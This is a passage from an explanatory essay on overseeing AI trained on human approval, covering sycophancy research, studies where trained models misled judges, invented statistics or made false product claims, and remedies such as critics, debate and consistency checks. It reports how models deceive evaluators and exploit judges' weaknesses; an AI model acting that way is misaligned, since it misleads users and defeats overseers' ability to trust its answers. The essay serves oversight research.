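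Different designs are vulnerable to different kinds. An oracle trained on verdicts needs only the first, because a click on "approve" earns the reward even if the judge's values haven't changed. An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to attempt the second, since it could give them preferences that are easier to satisfy. The third would defeat almost any design that relies on a person's judgment.

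Armstrong considered a test for whether an AI has changed someone's values. It would be a warning sign if those values depended heavily on the details of the AI's goal, because if an AI had turned someone into a fanatic for its own convenience, a slightly different goal should have produced a different fanatic. The test fails for what he calls a yes-man, someone who agrees to anything the AI suggests, because a yes-man would be useful to AIs with many different goals. A judge seems quite likely to become a mild yes-man even if the AI doesn't plan it, for example by seeing hundreds of good answers and then approving the next one without reading it carefully.

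### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or endorsing what the user believes even when it is false, is the best-studied way for an AI to win approval without being right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy more common.

Take a question in which the user expresses a false belief. The AI either agrees or corrects the user, and before training it agrees with probability $p$. After ideal training with the usual penalty, the probability of agreeing is

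$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, and $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the penalty is strong, this is roughly the same as asking whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. It also matters how undecided the AI was, because training hardly changes an answer that it already gives nearly every time.

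With a weaker penalty, a few very high rewards can outweigh a lower average. Suppose the AI agrees with the user 20% of the time. Every correction has a reward of 1, and agreeing answers have a reward of 0, except for one in ten that flatters the user especially well and has a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, at 1 compared with 0.3. Training at $\beta=2$ reduces agreement from 20% to 17%, but training at $\beta=0.5$ raises it to 58%. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under a strong penalty would therefore be wrong to assume that it would fall further under a weaker one.

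Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the people who compare answers. In their idealised model, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when people's preference for them, measured in log-odds, is positive on average. The reward can therefore favour correction even if people favour agreement in most comparisons. For example, if people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

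To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. This figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot would agree, because the researchers instructed the model to write both kinds of answer.

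They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers. Raters who share the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and users who rate answers to their own questions always share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but it seems plausible, and it would be a reason not to train on users' own ratings.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including base models that had only learned to predict text. It used multiple-choice questions and measured a "gap" and a "push" on a logarithmic scale. The gap is the lead that a model's own answer has over the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can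 change only if the push is at least as large as the gap. For example, a push of 2 is enough to overturn a preference of 60% to 30% (a gap of 0.7), but not one of 90% to 5% (a gap of 2.9).

Every base model already moved towards a claim in the question. In 196 of 200 comparisons, a base model and its released descendant ranked a pair of suggestions the same way, for example giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Some of this isn't deference, because just mentioning an option, without saying it was right, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

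Backing down in conversation had a different origin. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. Replies that named a wrong answer were even more effective, and later-stage models switched to that answer 61–100% of the time. When the same sentence appeared in the original question, they gave the wrong answer only 12–52% of the time.

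In the Tülu-3 family of models, this behaviour was strongest after the model had learned to imitate sample answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at every stage of training. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on the details of the training, although Yao and colleagues can't say which ones. Their main tests used fairly small models that gave a one-letter answer without reasoning first.

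The gap also affects how developers should read tests for sycophancy. Later training multiplied the models' lead for their own answers by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model simply because it is harder to persuade, which makes it equally hard to correct when it is wrong.

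### Judges before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether training on human approval makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first was rewarded by a model that predicted human judgments, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot answers. The second was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

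Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. The catch rates below cover cases that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and source of reward | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Change in approval |
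|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 59% | 35% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% | +14.3 points |

The judges seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In one case the trained model had invented economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that judges wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% but had failed the judge's first test.

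In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for the AI to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the drops in catch rate are not a reliable guide to what ordinary training does, and the original study is best read as an early attempt at the right measurement.

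*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training for satisfaction makes an AI more likely to make claims regardless of whether they are true. In its shopping scenarios, an assistant helps someone who wants a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant could see about the cheapest product. When the assistant could see that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

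Top ratings and misleading language both rose after training. More than 80% of responses got a perfect satisfaction score of 5, an increase of 48%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and "paltering", using true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. For example, a response might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were much smaller, about 8–10%.

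An AI model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. In two checks with 1,200 and 300 people, its labels matched the majority view 70–90% of the time, although the people agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The satisfaction scores came from "evaluators", with no indication of whether these were people or models, so the scores are weak evidence about how human judges would react. The false claims about products are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

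The experiment is also the nearest of these to a test of latent knowledge. Liang and colleagues estimated what a model believed from the probabilities it gave when answering a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what it told the shopper. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|$$

where $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the model's belief and its claim. An index of 0 means that claims track beliefs perfectly (or invert them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model apparently kept much of its information about the products but reported it less faithfully. A multiple-choice answer is still an output, though, and it might not show what the model believes.

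### How well AIs persuade people

Training on approval is more dangerous if there are many false answers that an AI could make persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that show how persuasive current AIs can be. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

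The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Nobody in any group did as well as the AIs on average:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
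| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

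People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. It had an equally weak correlation with the listener's sense of having learned a lot.

However, these results don't directly measure how often judges catch errors. The researchers asked people for their opinions on policies and didn't pay them to find mistakes. They also instructed the AIs to persuade, so the experiments don't show that training on verdicts would produce the same behaviour. A judge with sources and a reason to look for errors would probably do better, but would still have to check 37 claims instead of 12.

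In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. Persuading people to take a specific action is hacking in Armstrong's first sense, though many people would endorse this cause anyway.

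When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seems less likely to change people's values permanently, but this is weak evidence about an assistant that someone consults every day. The fading also does little to help a developer who collects verdicts immediately after the judge has read the answer, when the effect is strongest.

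### Rewards that favour correct answers

Misleading answers aren't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for correct answers only, and had people judge 160 of the same 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers fooled the judges far less often than after training on the human-like reward. (The dispute over their code is a reason for caution here too.)

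Because the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, its arguments on the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". On the programs, however, judges became more confident and better calibrated. An oracle trained only on an answer key may be more accurate without being easier to check.

Better rater preferences can reduce sycophancy even without an answer key. Shapira and colleagues separated questions where a reward model scored agreement with the user's mistake higher from those where it scored correction higher. They had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy increased with the number of answers on the first group of questions, but the same procedure reduced it on the second. If raters reliably prefer a polite correction to a pleasant falsehood, training on their verdicts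 should therefore make an AI correct people more as training goes on.

Where raters can't do this, a developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its original level is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where training raised agreement from 20% to 58%, the penalty is about 0.86, and subtracting it brings agreement back to 20%. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty mathematically but don't test it in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when users only hint at what they believe. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the AI to contradict users who were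 right.

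## Helping judges with sources, criticism and debate

On hard questions the developer doesn't know which beliefs are false, so she can't penalise an AI for agreeing with them. But she can help her judges find out, and even a modest improvement in their verdicts may change what the AI learns.

### Quoted sources

The easiest way to help judges is to show them where an answer came from. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early example, searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers. Raters could then check whether a passage supported a claim, which is much quicker than researching the claim themselves.

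But a supported claim can still mislead. In the migraine drug example, suppose patients in both groups of the trial started with 5 attacks a month. An oracle answers that attacks fell by 24% among patients on the drug, and quotes the sentence in the trial report that says they fell from 5.0 to 3.8. The quotation is genuine and supports the claim. But the oracle leaves out the next sentence, which says that attacks also fell, to 4.0, among patients on the dummy pill. A judge who only checks for support will pass this answer. To catch the problem, she has to decide whether the quotation the oracle chose fairly represents the evidence.

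A judge also has to decide whether to trust the source. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI fact-checker that based its argument on an inauthentic source and wrongly concluded that a claim about gun control was true. Professional fact-checkers had used the same source only as an example of where the claim was spreading. They also noticed that the claim confused a ban on assault weapons with a complete ban on guns. Checking that the source existed and contained the quoted words would not have revealed either mistake.

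Showing judges more evidence seems to help, as long as the AI doesn't also tell them what to conclude. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers, which improved their accuracy. When the assistant showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the developer gains little from having a person there.

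Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. One simple way to do this is to let the AI rate the answers it is confident about and have people rate the rest. This saves a lot of effort, but people would never see the AI's confident mistakes.

### Criticism from another AI

A second AI can act as a critic and list possible faults in an answer. The judge then decides which are real, which is usually easier than finding them.

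In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this on summaries of short texts. One typical criticism was that a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was inside a video game. People who saw the critic's comments found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and assisted judges found the intended flaw 50% more often.

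Most of the flaws that assisted judges reported came from the critic. It supplied about as many as unassisted judges found in total, and the assisted judges added only about half that number themselves. There may have been fewer left to find, or the judges may have stopped looking once they had the critic's list.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flaws in an answer with how well they could explain them. The researchers found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but saw no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. So a critic may have evidence that an answer is bad and still be unable to give the judge anything to check.

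In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. They paid contractors to plant and record subtle bugs in AI-written programs. The contractors tried each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least one time in three. Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT did.

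CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and flagged trivial ones. Reviewers who started from its list often deleted some of its comments, but not all the bad ones. Their reviews were much more complete than those people wrote alone, but contained more false or petty complaints. CriticGPT's own reviews contained the most. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off hard to avoid, because a critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones.

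The EduPanel experts failed to reject 60% of the planted scores that were too harsh, which gives a rough idea of how often people let unfair criticism stand.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had already rated "flawless". People who used its criticism to recheck answers in which it had reported a problem found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without criticism, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a false criticism. Even so, it suggests that people had approved many faulty answers in the training data.

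The latest test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), used no human judges. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An oracle that quotes selectively also leaves out information, so AI critics may be weakest where quoted sources most need checking.

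Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which is a serious gap if a developer wants to combine critics. If five critics each raise a false alarm on 10% of right answers, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to 41% of right answers. A critic is much more useful to a judge who can tell when it is wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, and the judge looks only at what it flags. If she upholds 90% of the valid objections and 25% of the invalid ones, she catches $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of the wrong answers and rejects $0.4 \times 0.25 = 10\%$ of the right ones. If she upholds every objection, she catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 40% of the right ones.

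### Debate

In a debate, the AI that gave the answer can reply to the critic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AIs on questions that people can't judge directly. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, a person decides which is right, and the winner earns the reward.

Debate is meant to narrow an argument to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long and complicated change to a program. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The first AI defends the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library of existing code, saying that the library doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second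 replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without having to understand the program.

Debate favours the truth only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and his co-authors said themselves. If it is, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training will favour the truth. The condition fails if a liar can trick or confuse the judge, or keep arguing until the judge gives up. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports some evidence for this condition, since AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. But the questions were subjective, so there was no right answer to compare the beliefs with. An AI that argues best for its own beliefs has an advantage when it is honest, but this helps the judge find the truth only if those beliefs are true.

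### Debates before human judges

The first experiments were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested short debates about long texts that the judges couldn't read in full. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates didn't make the judges more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result with longer debates and skilled human debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and a judge who hadn't read it had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Together, they could reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story per round.

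After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her final score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability she gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she extended the debate. Stopping at once with 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32. Reaching 95% after four extensions scores −0.27, which is only slightly better. Without this charge for time, the debaters could have gone on until they had quoted the whole story, and the judge would have known as much as they did.

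Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after what researchers call consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter.

The reasons for the judges' mistakes are encouraging for debate. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the errors after consultancy, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which better advisers should do more often. But only 19 people took part, and they served as both debaters and judges. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate was no better than consultancy.

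Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid a text from the judges but used stronger AIs as debaters. Debate helped the judges there, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. This suggests persuasiveness can be useful when both sides have it.

In these experiments the judge could rely on genuine quotations from a text that settled the question. Two more recent studies used questions about the real world, on which the judges already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

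Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with the single adviser. Among sceptics it was about 5 points higher, which could be chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report how judges responded to the single adviser, depending on whether the adviser and the judge's first answer were right. The table shows how often the judge's final answer was correct:

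| | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49% | 19% |

An adviser who was wrong persuaded about half of the judges who had been correct to change their answer. An adviser who was right persuaded three-quarters of the judges who had been mistaken. So the truth had a small advantage even without an opposing adviser.

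These figures also show how much the comparison depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. Overall, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If an adviser is right a share $a$ of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

$$0.84\,a + 0.37\,(1-a)$$

This equals debate's 70% when $a$ is about 0.7. With an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time without debate. The case for debate is therefore strongest where developers can't assume that the AI is usually right, for instance because it has learned to argue for whatever judges will approve.

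The judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' confidence by squared error, where lower is better, and found 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence ratings after debate were barely more informative than no opinion, though much better than those after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater on both sides. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge read one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

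Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 of the 16 points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. In a group that size, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points either way, so the judges may have done no better than chance after the debate. The 9-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

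The low score is probably related to the evidence available to the judges. In the story experiment, judges could trust every quotation, but here they had little evidence beyond two confident accounts of something they knew nothing about.

Filtering or combining verdicts can make such judges more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 75% confident afterwards, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% (in a pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups). Raising the threshold to 85% kept only 28% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy further. Combining independent votes from several judges gave an accuracy of 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

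### Debates before AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use weaker AIs instead. The results vary so much from one AI to another that they are a poor guide to how human judges would do.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these AIs already had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people scored 78.5% on the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without those personas.

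A judge's general ability seems to matter. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable AI judges did better at judging debates, while more capable debaters did not win more often. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in all four of that study's oversight games, including debate, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

A result from Carro and colleagues bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They had three copies of the same AI discuss a debate, after instructing some of them to hold a false belief. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer. The pattern was reversed on panels of different AIs, so the problem may be the lack of variety more than any special strength of false arguments.

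Carro and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained to win. Such training could change the results, as training an oracle on verdicts does. They cite two studies from 2026 in which researchers trained AIs through debate. In one, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. In the other, AIs trained through debate exploited the reward less than those given ordinary training on AI feedback.

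### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debater may be able to lie safely by making an argument too large to search. Suppose Alice, an AI, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob, her opponent, knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, he has to say which, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number.

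This is an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the example from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020 after it arose unprompted in experiments. Bob can't just tell the judge there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. If each claim rests on $q$ smaller ones, only one of them false, and the debate goes down $d$ levels, Bob will find the flaw by guessing once in $q^d$ debates. With ten smaller claims at each step and six levels, that is once in a million.

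An earlier protocol, from 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For the computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The protocol therefore loses debate's main attraction, that most of the argument never has to be written down.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop asking Bob to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob only has to estimate how likely each of her claims is to be true:

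1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The protocol draws a random set of true and false values from them and works out whether the larger claim would hold.
4. If the result goes the way Alice bet, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If it goes the other way, she loses and he gains.
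5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process for higher stakes. At the lowest level, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

For example, if Bob gives a claim a 30% chance and Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.7 times that round's stake if the claim holds and loses 0.3 times the stake if it doesn't. She profits on average only if Bob's estimate was too low.

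This takes away the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both AIs know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and also say there is no chance that all ten are true. Alice has to pick one claim to pursue, and it will probably be true, so Bob's 90% is only 10 points too low. If she obfuscates again at the next level, he will be off by about one point. She can't gain much by exposing errors this small.

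The protocol must also reward correct arguments, which requires an assumption called stability. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

If 8 of 12 studies support a drug, the claim that most of them support it fails once 2 of the 8 are overturned. If we choose the 2 at random, each of those 8 has a 25% chance of being overturned, so a 25% doubt about each one can be enough to make the conclusion false, and $\rho = 4$. A 12-step proof is more fragile because a single wrong step makes it invalid. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong, but the proof certainly fails, so $\rho = 12$.

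Without stability, a dishonest Bob could hide a large error. For example, he could reject a correct 12-step proof by expressing slight doubt about every step, and Alice would find no single step where he was very wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Alice's average payoff over a debate with $d$ levels below the question. If she answers honestly, can answer every smaller claim correctly and has a stable argument, she can count on at least

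$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does, apart from a small share of questions on which these conditions may fail. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice answers correctly})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by spending more computing power. If Alice is right only 60% of the time, her payoff is at most about 60% of what an honest Alice can guarantee. Training that maximises her payoff should therefore push her towards correct answers. It should also learn faster than guessing would allow, because a useful signal appears about once in $\rho^d$ debates instead of once in $q^d$. With $\rho = 2$, $q = 5$ and six levels, that is once in 64 debates instead of once in 15,625.

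The second result holds even when Alice's argument is unstable, so the protocol stays safe but can reject correct answers that have no stable argument. Long chains of exact steps are normal in mathematics, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters produce proofs in Lean there and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

Other assumptions may be harder to meet. Bob needs computing power that grows with $2^{3q}$, which is a factor of 64 for two claims at a time but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her argument into very few parts. The guarantee also concerns averages and doesn't promise that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. Training has to reach the equilibrium that the theory describes, and how to do this with real language models is still an open question. (The theory itself has needed repair. The version of July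 2026 corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in the wrong way.)

The proof also assumes the judge's verdict on the last small claim is correct. If judges are consistently wrong about some kind of small claim, the debaters will learn to answer as the judges would.

### Chess players with a dishonest adviser

Many people who use an oracle will have no opposing adviser to expose its lies. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to find out how people should treat such an oracle. A player gets advice from an AI that is far better at chess than either player. The AI may be friendly and try to help the player win, or deceptive and try to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which one they have.

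Suppose the player would win half of their games alone, 99% by always obeying a friendly oracle and 1% by always obeying a deceptive one. If the oracle is friendly 30% of the time, a player who obeys blindly will win about 30% of games and would do better to ignore the advice. A player who wins more than half of their games must be telling good advice from bad. Researchers could lower the share of friendly oracles until players did best by ignoring all advice. Reaching that point at 40% would be a worse sign for oracles in general than reaching it at 20%.

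To see whether the advice makes a difference, Miller and colleagues would have the player choose a move before hearing the oracle. The player could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. The researchers would also have to watch for players in desperate positions. A player with a 5% chance of winning might follow almost any advice, because a friendly oracle could save the game and a deceptive one could do little more harm. In that case, following the advice wouldn't show whether the player can judge it.

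Both oracles have a difficult task. The deceptive one has to recommend moves that look good to a human but turn out badly later, and it loses its influence if the player recognizes one of them as a trick. It may have to give some good advice to earn trust, but that could put the player in a winning position. The friendly one can't just recommend the strongest move, because very strong moves often look strange to people, as the grandmasters found with AlphaZero. The deceptive oracle could also offer any reassurance that the friendly one offers.

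The researchers would first train the oracles with an AI as the player, since training takes millions of games, and then have the oracles advise people. They also suggest varying the length of the messages, letting the player ask questions, and having the friendly and deceptive oracles debate their recommendations in front of the player. The researchers could then check every disputed move with a chess engine and directly measure how often the player believes the refutation over the lie.

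## Checks that do not rest on the judge's opinion

Quoted sources, criticism and debate all depend on a person's final verdict, so they still fail on questions where people are consistently wrong. A developer can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. She can compare an AI's answers with each other or with other AIs' answers, examine the numbers inside the AI, or ask it to admit its mistakes. She could also train a different kind of AI, one that is never rewarded for approval.

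### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a town is choosing a firm to run its ferry, and an oracle gives these probabilities:

- 30% that Arden wins the contract
- 20% that Birch wins it
- 60% that one of these two wins it

Only one firm can win, so the third number should be 50%, the sum of the other two. At least one of the three must be wrong, and the developer can tell this without knowing anything about ferries.

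*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives such checks a general form:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{S}(F(x_1),\dots,F(x_n))$$

If the questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have the logical relation $\mathcal{R}$, then the forecaster's probabilities $F(x_1),\dots,F(x_n)$ must have the relation $\mathcal{S}$. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ each ask whether one of two mutually exclusive events will happen, $x_3$ asks whether either will happen, and $\mathcal{S}$ is $F(x_1)+F(x_2)=F(x_3)$. A violation metric is zero exactly when $\mathcal{S}$ holds.

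One of the paper's metrics uses arbitrage, or profit without risk. Suppose the oracle must trade tickets that pay £1 if an event happens, priced at its own probabilities. A trader buys an Arden ticket for 30p and a Birch ticket for 20p, then sells the oracle an "either" ticket for 60p. She keeps 10p whatever happens, because she receives £1 and owes £1 if Arden or Birch wins, and no ticket pays if neither does.

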